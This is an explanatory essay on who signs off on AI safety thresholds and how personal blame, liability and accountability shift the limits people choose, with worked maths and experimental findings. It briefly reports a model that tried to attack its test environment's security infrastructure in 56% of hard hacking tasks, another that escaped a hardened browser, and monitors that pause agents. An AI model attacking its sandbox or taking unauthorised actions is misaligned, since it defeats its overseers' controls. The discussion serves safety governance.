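# Personal sign-off on AI safety thresholds and its effect on the limits people choose

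## Safety limits for AI systems and what it means to sign one

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often decide in advance how much they will let a system do. A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer uses it in its own service or workplace. Either can set a threshold, or limit, which is a written level of capability, behaviour or risk at which somebody must take a stated action, such as adding safeguards or stopping a release. Some organisations also require a named person to approve the limit, or a decision made under it, so that others can later ask that person to answer for it. The recorded approval is a sign-off, and the person who gives it is the signer.

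METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time.

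### Three examples

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

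The definition doesn't specify a test score. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, and in an expert-led trial it had escaped a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. Someone at OpenAI had to decide whether results like these met the definition's requirement of "many hardened real-world critical systems". The company then separately judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

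A limit can also concern what a system does. For example, an insurer that uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, to process claims might commit to withdrawing the agent if it takes unauthorised actions in more than one task in 1,000. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, allows such limits. A developer's risk tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, but they may also include propensities, meaning what a model tends to do.

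Propensities are hard to measure. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to in 56% of the tests, which the company ran without its production safeguards. Astra never tried, but its true rate could still be above zero. If *n* independent tests produce no unauthorised action, the true rate *p* could, at 95% confidence, be as high as the value that solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. The insurer would therefore need about 3,000 clean tests to support its limit of one in 1,000. After 300 clean tests, it could rule out only rates above one in 100.

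Deployers also set alert levels. Suppose the insurer runs a monitor that scores each of the agent's actions from 0 to 100 for suspicion and pauses the task at 80 until a clerk has reviewed it. Lowering the alert level to 60 would make the limit stricter. The monitor would have fewer misses, where something dangerous gets through, but more false alarms, where it stops something safe. Raising the level to 95 would loosen the limit and have the opposite effect. OpenAI runs a similar monitor on Astra. The monitor can pause a task and ask the user to review an action, and the company warns that it will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

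### Kinds of threshold

Developers can mean different things by a "cyber threshold". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies OpenAI's as capability-based, because it depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, because it depends on how much extra harm to expect from the model compared with a world without generative AI. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. For AI that automates AI research, which could cause harm in many ways, the paper proposes a limit on pace, which a model crosses if it breaks the existing trend in AI progress.

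Their outcome-based limits rest on a simple formula. For each route of attack, expected yearly harm is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. Take some invented figures. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, which comes to $20 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the total is $60 million, and AI accounts for $40 million of it. Anterola and colleagues call their own inputs for cyber attacks illustrative, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support any number. Anyone who signs a limit stated in expected harm is also signing for the guesses that feed it.

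Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young. That is reasonable, but it affects sign-off, because whoever interprets a limit stated in words is also partly setting it.

### Who handles a limit, and what a signature covers

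A limit needs somebody to propose the number or wording, somebody to measure the system, somebody to approve, and somebody with the power to stop a release. At the imaginary insurer, a risk analyst proposed one in 1,000, a test engineer chooses the tasks and runs the trials, the head of claims approves, and only the chief technology officer can switch the agent off. In a small firm, one person might do all of this.

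Real arrangements vary too. Bengio and colleagues report that at the chip maker NVIDIA, engineers document the results for the lowest risk tiers, while the second-highest tier needs approval from a business unit leader and the highest needs approval from an independent committee. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and recommends safeguards. The division of these powers matters because a head of claims who approves the limit but cannot switch off the agent has signed for something she does not fully control. An engineer can also effectively loosen the limit by picking easy test tasks, without signing anything.

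Suppose the insurer's file contains a single page, which records a limit of one unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks, a test result of 0.4 per 1,000, and the words "Approved: M. Okafor". Okafor is the head of claims. The approval could mean at least three things, and a reader cannot tell from the page which one Okafor meant.

| The signature covers | What Okafor asserts | What an inquiry would ask her after an accident |
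|---|---|---|
| Setting | One in 1,000 is the right limit | Why not one in 10,000? |
| Applying | This agent falls within the limit | Did the tests resemble the agent's real work? |
| Vouching | The process behind the limit and the tests was sound | How did you know that the team had followed it? |

AI developers have examples of each, or something close to it. OpenAI's internal group approves the threat models, or accounts of how severe harm could come about, to which the company ties its thresholds. This is close to setting a threshold. Under a 2024 policy at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" received reports arguing that a new model was safely below the thresholds. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes their role as approving or denying these reports, which is applying a threshold.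 In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external review of the company's risk reports. An outside reviewer who endorses a report comes closest to vouching.

Only a person who sets the limit can change the written number. A person who applies it can still change its effect, for instance by requiring more tests before approval or by interpreting a borderline result generously. A person who vouches has less room to do either, and mainly influences how carefully other people work.

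### Responsible, answerable, liable and to blame

Suppose the agent later deletes several hundred claims. People will say that Okafor is "responsible", and they could mean several things by it.

Being responsible for a task means having the job of seeing that it gets done. The test engineer is responsible for testing from the day she starts the job, whether or not anything goes wrong.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a damaged public image. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. By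 this test, signing a safety limit creates no accountability if nobody has the standing to question the signer.

Liability is a narrower, legal concept. A liable person may have to pay damages or a fine, lose a licence or face prosecution. Liability is personal when it falls on the individual and not only on the organisation. Okafor might have to explain herself to the insurer's board, with her job at stake, and still owe the claimants nothing.

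In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that people are to blame for a harm only when their faulty actions caused it. They add that an organisation or a law can also make people accountable for a harm they did not directly cause, because they can afford to pay compensation, can explain what happened, or hold a certain position. Sign-off often creates this second kind of accountability, so Okafor may have to answer for the deleted claims even after studying every test result carefully.

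### The problem of many hands

The usual reason for making someone answerable by position is that it can be very hard to find someone responsible afterwards. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that no one can be held to account for the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) starts from two ordinary tests of moral responsibility. The person's act or omission must have caused the outcome, in the sense that it would not have happened otherwise, and the person must have acted without ignorance or compulsion. Organisations give people excuses on both counts. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true at work, where one employee can replace another. But if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause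 if the outcome would have depended on it had no one else's act been enough to bring it about. He also holds that ignorance of a particular mistake does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

Even then, each person's error tends to look small beside the harm, and Thompson thinks that all the individual blame added together can still fall short of it. Investigators may also prefer not to blame individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to do so, and one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands this reasoning but thinks the decision had serious drawbacks, because an analysis that leaves out individuals is a poor guide for their successors.

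AI increases the number of parties who share responsibility. Bengio and colleagues list data and cloud providers, model developers and hosting platforms among those who each manage part of the risk, with limited information passing between them. A separate problem is the "responsibility gap", a term that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces to Andreas Matthias in 2004. It arises when makers lack control over a machine that acts in ways they could not foresee, which makes it hard to hold them responsible. In either situation, a signature can identify someone to question, but it cannot give that person control over the machine.

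Thompson's own remedy is close to sign-off. He would name overseers in advance and hold them accountable for monitoring how the organisation works and for making or recommending changes where needed. They should be both independent and well informed, though he admits that these requirements conflict, since much of the useful knowledge comes from friends inside the organisation. His remedy involves more people, with more precisely defined responsibilities. He also recognises that when individuals are named, people who could not have prevented the outcome may be unfairly sanctioned, or may "take responsibility" in public and suffer no consequences. Either could easily happen to a signer who has no power to stop a release.

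### What naming a signer might change

Naming a signer establishes whom to question after a failure. Whether it also makes AI systems safer depends on what the signer does beforehand, expecting to be questioned. That expectation could change the quality of their judgment, where they set the limit, or both.

Suppose a company reviews 100 AI systems, 10 of which are dangerous. With no named signer, it lets 4 dangerous systems through and stops 18 safe ones. If with a signer it lets 2 dangerous systems through and stops 9 safe ones, it has become better at telling dangerous systems from safe ones. If it instead lets 2 through but stops 35 safe ones, it may be no better at telling them apart, because a stricter limit alone could produce that result. Counting only the dangerous systems let through would not distinguish these two outcomes. If it lets 6 through and stops 8 safe ones, the company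 may simply have loosened its limit.

Requiring a named person to sign off on a safety limit might improve the judgment behind it, change the limit itself, or do both. If the limit changes, it could become stricter or looser.

A decision is defensive when the decider chooses an option they think is worse for the people they serve because it is safer for themselves. Such a decision could make a limit stricter or looser. Okafor might choose a strict limit if she would lose her job over a miss and nobody would notice a false alarm. She might choose a loose one if her superiors hold every week of delay against her and the harm would surface years later at another firm. Or she might leave the number where it is and word the rest so vaguely that no test result could clearly breach it.

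## How personal exposure changes the limit a person chooses

Whether Okafor sets a stricter or a looser limit than she thinks best depends on how much each kind of mistake would hurt her, compared with how much it would hurt everyone else. Signal detection theory offers a way to calculate the effect. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to pick out signals from noise, and researchers now also use it to study how people screen baggage and read mammograms.

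### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose a company gives each AI system a danger score before release and stops any system that scores above a cut-off, *t*, so a lower cut-off is a stricter limit. Of every 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. Scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for safe systems and 2 for dangerous ones. The distance between the means, *d*, measures how well the tests separate the two groups. When *d* is 2, a randomly chosen dangerous system outscores a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time.

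Because the curves overlap, any cut-off will produce some mistakes. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. For a system that scores *x*, stopping is the better choice if releasing it has the higher expected cost:

0.1 × D(x) × M > 0.9 × S(x) × F,

where D(x) and S(x) are the heights of the dangerous and safe curves at *x*. Rearranging gives

D(x) / S(x) > b, where b = (0.9 × F) / (0.1 × M).

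For these two normal curves, the ratio on the left equals e<sup>dx − d²/2</sup>. Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives the best cut-off:

t = d/2 + ln(b)/d.

Landy derives the same formula in *Signal Detection Theory*. If *b* is 1, the logarithm is zero, so the cut-off lies halfway between the two means. As the consequences of a miss get worse, *b* gets smaller and the cut-off falls.

If a miss harms society 90 times as much as a false alarm, *b* is 0.1 and *t* is −0.15. The company then stops 56% of the safe systems and misses 1.6% of the dangerous ones. At this ratio, every other cut-off is worse for society, including those that stop fewer safe systems.

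A signer may weigh the mistakes differently. One who worries mainly about delay might consider a miss only 9 times as bad as a false alarm, while one who fears for her job might consider it 900 times as bad. The table shows the limit each signer would choose and the resulting harm to society if the true ratio is still 90, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

| How much worse a miss feels | Distance *d* | Cut-off *t* | Safe systems stopped | Dangerous systems missed | Cost to society per 1,000 systems |
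|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 times | 2 | −0.15 | 56% | 1.6% | 646 |
| 9 times | 2 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 1,571 |
| 900 times | 2 | −1.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 818 |
| 90 times | 3 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% | 314 |
| 900 times | 3 | −0.04 | 51% | 0.1% | 473 |

If the tests stay the same, fear reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The signer who feels a ratio of 900 misses almost no dangerous systems, but her choices cause society nearly as much loss as the 900 that would come from releasing no systems. Better tests, with *d* at 3, reduce both kinds of error. A careful signer can improve the tests, for instance by sending back a weak evaluation or asking for trials that resemble the system's real work.

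In the last row of the table, a frightened signer with better tests does less damage than a calm one with ordinary tests, even though her limit is too strict. Better tests also reduce fear's effect on the limit. Exaggerating the harm of a miss tenfold moves the cut-off by ln(10)/*d*, which is 1.15 when *d* is 2 and 0.77 when it is 3. Lynn and Barrett, in *"Utilizing" signal detection theory*, likewise describe an inverse relationship between the size of a decider's bias and their ability to tell the cases apart. So personal exposure could do some good on balance if it makes people test harder. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it does.

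The formula depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so if the company could charge Okafor 1% of the cost of every miss and every false alarm, she would leave the cut-off at −0.15. She would also have a weak reason to improve the tests, because raising *d* from 2 to 3 saves society 332 units per 1,000 systems and she would keep about 3 of them. Doubling both charges would double her reason to take care without moving the limit. In practice, misses tend to come to light, but false alarms are hard to charge for because a company that stops a system seldom finds out whether it was safe.

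### How well the assumptions hold

The example assumes that everyone knows what share of systems is dangerous. Suppose Okafor honestly believes the figure is 1% rather than 10%. With a cost ratio of 90, her best cut-off is then 1.05, almost the same as for the signer who thought 10% were dangerous but felt a ratio of only 9. An inquiry that looked only at the cut-off could not tell whether a signer was optimistic about the systems or indifferent to victims.

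The assumption that scores follow normal curves matters most for signers with extreme ratios. If the scores instead follow Laplace curves, which have the same spread but heavier tails, a very low score is weaker evidence of safety. At a ratio of 90, the best cut-off stops 38% of safe systems and misses 3.8% of dangerous ones. At a ratio of 900, no score is low enough to justify release, so the signer stops every system.

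People may not follow the formula even when they have nothing personal at stake. Landy reports that when one error becomes more serious or one case more common, people usually move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) report in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* that animals sometimes move theirs too far when the rewards are unequal. These findings come mostly from simple perceptual tasks, which are only loosely comparable to approving an AI system. But suppose a signer with no personal stake moves only halfway from the midpoint of 1 to the best cut-off of −0.15. She misses 5.7% of dangerous systems, and society loses about 820 units through her choices, as much as through those of the frightened signer. A moderate fear of misses would improve her choices by moving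 her cut-off closer to the best one.

Where nobody states a cut-off, each person may apply a different one. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using another imaging method. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) reports that the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Their accuracy also varied greatly between bases but was quite consistent within each base. This suggests that a base's training and equipment mattered more than individual diligence. If so, threatening the technician who signs the inspection sheet might move their cut-off without making them much better at finding cracks.

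A limit can also be so strict that people abandon it. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate but said nothing about false alarms, and manufacturers complied. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because the alarms were seriously distracting pilots and air traffic controllers. A signer who fears only misses is likely to overlook false alarms in much the same way as those buyers.

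### Why punishing breaches loosens limits

In the cases discussed so far, a stricter limit protects the signer because it prevents harm that others could blame her for. But when others blame her for breaches of the limit itself, a stricter limit exposes her to more blame because it is easier to breach.

Return to the insurer's limit of one unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks. If the agent handles 5,000 tasks a month, the limit allows 5 incidents. Suppose the agent's true rate is exactly one in 1,000, and incidents occur independently. The number in a month then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* incidents is

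P(k) = e<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>k</sup> / k!,

where λ is the average, here 5. By chance alone, the agent will have more than 5 incidents in 38% of months. If Okafor must explain every breach to the board, she can expect to do so four or five times a year, although the agent is performing exactly as she said it would. If she writes a limit of 10 instead, the agent will breach it in 1.4% of months, and she has an 85% chance of getting through a whole year without a breach.

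The looser limit is more likely to miss a real increase in incidents. If the true rate doubles to 10 incidents a month, the agent exceeds the limit of 5 in 93% of months but the limit of 10 in only 42%, so with the looser limit the insurer would wait more than two months on average for the first warning. A limit of 15 would suit Okafor even better, but at the doubled rate it would produce a warning in only about 5% of months.

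Real incidents often come in clusters, as they do at banks. Regulators count the days on which a bank's trading loss exceeds its value-at-risk, the bank's own estimate of a loss that it should rarely exceed. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that these breaches increased when volatility returned to the markets. Clustering makes a loose limit more attractive to the signer. If the insurer's agent averages 2.5 incidents a month in half of the months and 7.5 in the other half, the overall average is still 5, but the agent breaches the limit of 10 in about 7% of months, five times as often as with a steady average of 5.

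Some banks have set risk estimates that their actual losses almost never exceed. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) studied the six largest Canadian commercial banks. Losses exceeded the banks' estimates on two of 7,354 trading days, when about 74 such days would have been expected. They estimate that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%, and they attribute this to several factors, including extreme caution and a failure to account fully for how risks in different businesses offset each other. They don't highlight fear of penalties as a reason, so the study shows how wide the margin in a self-set limit can become, but not that punishment widened it.

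Banks also have a reason to understate their risk, because reporting less risk allows them to hold less capital. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* explains that regulators count breaches to discourage this. The finance researcher Sizova nonetheless found evidence of under-reporting under rules that raise a bank's capital charge as its breaches mount. A bank that overstates its risk has to hold more capital. Okafor faces no such penalty for writing 10 instead of 5, and unless someone else imposes one, she has no incentive to offset her fear of a breach.

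### Four grounds for blame

Others could blame a signer for harm, for a breach, for delay, or for departing from what other companies do. These kinds of blame push the limit in different directions.

A signer who could be blamed for harm that gets past the limit has a reason to choose a strict one, but only if she expects somebody to trace the harm back to her decision. The effect may be small if five managers approved the same agent, or if the harm is spread thinly over thousands of customers.

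A signer who would be blamed for a breach has a reason to prefer a loose written limit, if she can influence the number. If she only applies somebody else's limit, she can instead define "incident" narrowly or find reasons not to count one. A signer who fears blame for both harm and breaches might write a limit of 10 incidents and privately act at 5. This could protect customers quite well, but outsiders who rely on the published number would not know about the stricter one. The board would also lose its chance to question her when incidents rise from 5 to 9.

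Managers who expect to be blamed for delay have more to lose personally from a false alarm, which gives them a reason to choose a looser limit. Delay is also easy to attribute, because colleagues know within the week which manager held up the launch.

The risk of blame for departing from industry custom works differently, because it pulls signers towards whatever limit their peers have chosen. Suppose most firms use a cut-off of 1. A signer who thinks −0.15 is right will be tempted to loosen her limit, and one who prefers 1.5 will be tempted to tighten hers. If the stricter signer follows the others, she has some protection after an accident, since she can say that any competent person would have done the same. Whether copying is good for society depends on whether the first firms chose well. If each later firm copies them, ten identical limits may reflect only one independent judgment.

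These pressures can cancel out. A signer who would lose her job over either a serious accident or a long delay might choose a limit near the right one, but only by luck, because nothing ensures that she fears the two outcomes in proportion to the harm each would do to society.

### When nobody knows what the standard requires

A signer often doesn't know in advance what others will count as good enough. The law may require "reasonable" care, and a court will decide what that meant only after an accident. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that this uncertainty can make people either too cautious or not cautious enough.

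In their model a company chooses a level of risk, *x*. L(x) is the expected harm to others and F(x) is the probability that a court will find *x* too risky and make the company pay for all of the harm. At the best level for society, *x*\*, the company's private gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*),

where the dashes denote rates of change. The first part is the extra harm for which the company expects to escape payment, and it encourages risk. The second part reflects the greater chance of having to pay at all, and it encourages caution. If the whole expression is negative, the company will be too careful.

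In a hypothetical case, the expected harm at the best level of risk for society is $10 million, and the company has a 50% chance of being held liable, so it expects to pay $5 million. A further precaution would cost $1 million and reduce the expected harm to $9 million, which leaves society no better off. If the precaution also cuts the chance of liability to 30%, the company's expected payment falls by $2.3 million to $2.7 million, so it takes the precaution even though it is unnecessary. If the chance of liability stays at 50%, the expected payment falls by only $0.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company has reason to take less care than it should.

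A signer's choice depends largely on whether extra care gives her extra protection from blame. If investigators will read her file closely and each additional test makes them more likely to excuse her, she may test and restrict more than is useful. If blame will depend on politics or on how shocking the accident looks, extra care protects her little. Calfee and Craswell show that a chance of escaping liability regardless of conduct only reduces the care a defendant takes.

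They also find that too little care is most likely when the best level of risk is close to zero and the expected harm at that level is small. The most dangerous AI capabilities may not meet the second condition, because a tiny probability of an enormous loss can still amount to a large expected harm. Their main model assumes a company that cares only about average outcomes. A person who could lose their only career and house is unlikely to be so indifferent to risk, and by their analysis dislike of risk pushes towards too much caution.

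The shift in behaviour may be small, however. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that uncertainty mainly hurts people by making a regulator's disapproval more likely, whatever they do. They observe that sophisticated corporations will even accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. If Okafor gives in to the temptation to word her limit vaguely, whoever judges her afterwards will set the standard, so she may decide that a definite number is safer.

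### Harm that the signer will never pay for

An AI system could cause far more damage than any individual could pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will make the same choices whether they face a liability of $30,000 or $100,000.

How much limited assets weaken care depends on the legal rule. Suppose an accident would cause $100,000 of harm, and a $2,000 precaution would cut its probability from 10% to 6%. The precaution prevents $4,000 of harm on average, so it is worth its cost. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets would save only 4% of that, or $1,200, on average by taking the precaution, so they skip it. Under a negligence rule, people pay only if they failed to take proper care. The precaution then saves the same person the full expected payment of 10% of $30,000, or $3,000,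 so they take it. Someone with less than $20,000 would skip it under either rule.

A signer facing strict liability for a catastrophe would have little financial reason to distinguish a $10 million disaster from a $10 billion one if either would bankrupt them. They could also lose their job, licence or liberty, but these penalties are limited too. However, Friehe (2007) argues in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* that if people dislike risk, some who could not pay in full may take more care than some who could. A manager with modest savings may fear ruin more than a rich one fears a large bill.

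In Shavell's model, insurance weakens the reason to take care unless insurers can observe precautions, in which case they link premiums to them. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear plant whose insurer cannot tell how well the plant trains its operators. An employer that promises to cover a signer's damages acts as her insurer. It can see more of her work than an outside insurer could, though perhaps not whether she thought hard about the test results.

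A signer may also escape blame because the harm comes to light too late. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) studies a related problem in legal economics, in which people who cause harm never come before a court. Changing jobs can have a similar effect on accountability at work. If 20% of managers leave each year and a harm takes four years to surface, the signer has a 41% chance of still being there. Suppose she expects no blame after leaving, so that a miss feels 37 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 90 times. In the earlier example, with *d* at 2, her cut-off rises from −0.15 to 0.29 and she misses 4.4% of dangerous systems instead of 1.6%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that blame ends when she leaves. Her old employer can no longer dismiss her, but she could still face a lawsuit or a damaged reputation.

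### Measured and unmeasured work

It is much easier to count breaches, delays and completed forms than to measure whether a signer looked for dangers that nobody had listed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), explains why rewarding easily measured work can damage work that is hard to measure.

The paper models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, so a stronger reward for one draws effort from the others. Its leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead them to spend more time on basic skills that the tests cover and less on curiosity and writing. A footnote mentions a South Carolina teacher whose employers caught her giving her geography pupils the answers to a state test. In the model, the harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. In some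 cases a fixed wage is best.

Penalties for things that a worker only partly controls also expose them to luck. If a company deducts an amount *a* from a signer's pay for every incident, she will want extra pay worth

½ × r × a² × v

to accept the risk, where *r* measures how much she dislikes risk and *v* is the variance in the number of incidents. For the insurer's agent, *v* is 5 a month. Doubling the penalty quadruples the extra pay, even if it does nothing to improve her judgment.

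The argument assumes that the tasks compete for attention, which they may not always do. A signer who investigates a breach can learn about a danger that nobody had thought of, in which case counting breaches would also help with the unmeasured work. Competition seems more likely when the penalty depends on the number of breaches counted, because a signer can reduce that number faster by relabelling an incident than by understanding it.

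Holmström and Milgrom also derive advice on dividing jobs. Each task should belong to one person, which supports naming a single signer for each limit. Where possible, one person should do the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another should do the rest, with weaker ones. At the insurer, the test engineer could answer for completing trials and reporting incidents on time, while Okafor answers for whether the limit makes sense and loses no pay over a single bad month. But she would then depend on the engineer's account of the incidents, and might know less about them than if she had counted them herself.

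## What experiments show about judgment under accountability

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people judge better when they expect to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this work and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people hear about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants to know how they reached their judgment. Under other conditions, people tend to say what the audience wants to hear or defend what they have already decided.

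### The audience and the timing

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested several of these conditions together in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their views on four policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants stayed anonymous, while others expected to justify their opinions on tape to another participant. The experimenters described this other participant as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after taking a position.

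The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity. A statement that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. An answer that explained why victims and criminals see the matter differently, and then set conditions for using the death penalty, scored 5. People who knew the audience's political views moved their opinions towards those views. The most complex thinking came from people who didn't know the audience's views and hadn't yet taken a position. Those who had already taken a position put most of their effort into justifying it.

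Both findings raise problems for sign-off. If Okafor knows that the insurer's board wants the AI agent launched by spring, she can guess which limit will please it. Signing also commits her to that limit, so if she is questioned only afterwards, she may mostly find better excuses for it. In a murder-trial experiment summarised in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, telling people they would be questioned helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

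Complex thinking isn't necessarily accurate, and opinions on capital punishment can't be checked against a correct answer. But conformity also appears among professionals. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that their own colleagues would find acceptable over information that was objectively more accurate. Audiences with unknown views may also be rare outside the laboratory. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters, whose job is to find out what the public thinks.

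### Judging the result or the method

An organisation can hold people to account for how their decisions turn out (outcome accountability) or for how well they make them (process accountability). Early experiments favoured process accountability. In a 1996 study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge the attitudes of others, and those who had to answer for their method gave better-calibrated probabilities. (A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) The researchers compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists other experiments in which process accountability led people to search more thoroughly for information or made them less inclined to keep investing in a failing project.

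The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability consistently improved judgment on simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but lost its advantage on tasks where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Adding up an AI system's failed safety tests is a simple task in this sense, while deciding whether its hacking skill is dangerous, given that it can also act unsupervised, is closer to a complex one. Patil and colleagues cite the same work for a stronger claim, that outcome accountability improved performance on complex tasks.

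Other results are less encouraging for process accountability. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports a null result. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to justify their procedures showed the decoy effect, where adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. In another, people accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow a rule that the experimenters had given them. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can prompt people to look for something better than the established procedure. However, abandoning a rule that works can also lead to mistakes.

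They also doubt that the early experiments were a fair comparison. Participants under process accountability usually didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to think about what they could defend to anybody. Real organisations have manuals, which an employee can satisfy without much thought. Experimenters also tended to promise the process group an interview about its reasoning, while the outcome group often got only a bonus for good results. Some of the benefit of process accountability may therefore have come from feeling respected.

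### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from a much longer experiment, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). The experiment followed 1,850 forecasters through a tournament run for the US intelligence community. Between August 2014 and June 2015, they could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and update their answers as often as they liked.

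Everyone took the same 90-minute forecasting course. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be scored on accuracy, on method, or on both equally. For half of the method score, other forecasters rated how useful the written reasoning was. The other half was based on four habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories.

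The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.5.

| Forecasters scored on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often a written rationale led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
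| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The gap between the first and last rows is modest, at 0.23 standard deviations. On yes-or-no questions, this is equivalent to always giving the right answer a 63% chance instead of 59%. The gap grew over the season. It was less clear among individual forecasters, and the overall difference was not statistically significant on one of the two measures of accuracy. People scored on method did write more persuasive explanations, which helped others, since 85% of the changes readers made improved their forecasts.

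In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more made more accurate forecasts. But the group with the strongest incentive to use the guidelines made the worst forecasts. Rewarding habits that accompany good judgment evidently doesn't guarantee it, which is what one would expect from Holmström and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work.

Chang and colleagues also report that a group with no accountability scored much worse than a comparable outcome group (0.411 against 0.282). This is weaker evidence that accountability itself helps, because the two groups were poorly matched, as the researchers acknowledge. The unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback on their results, which could explain much of the difference.

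The tournament also punished errors in an unusually even-handed way. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is

2 × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²],

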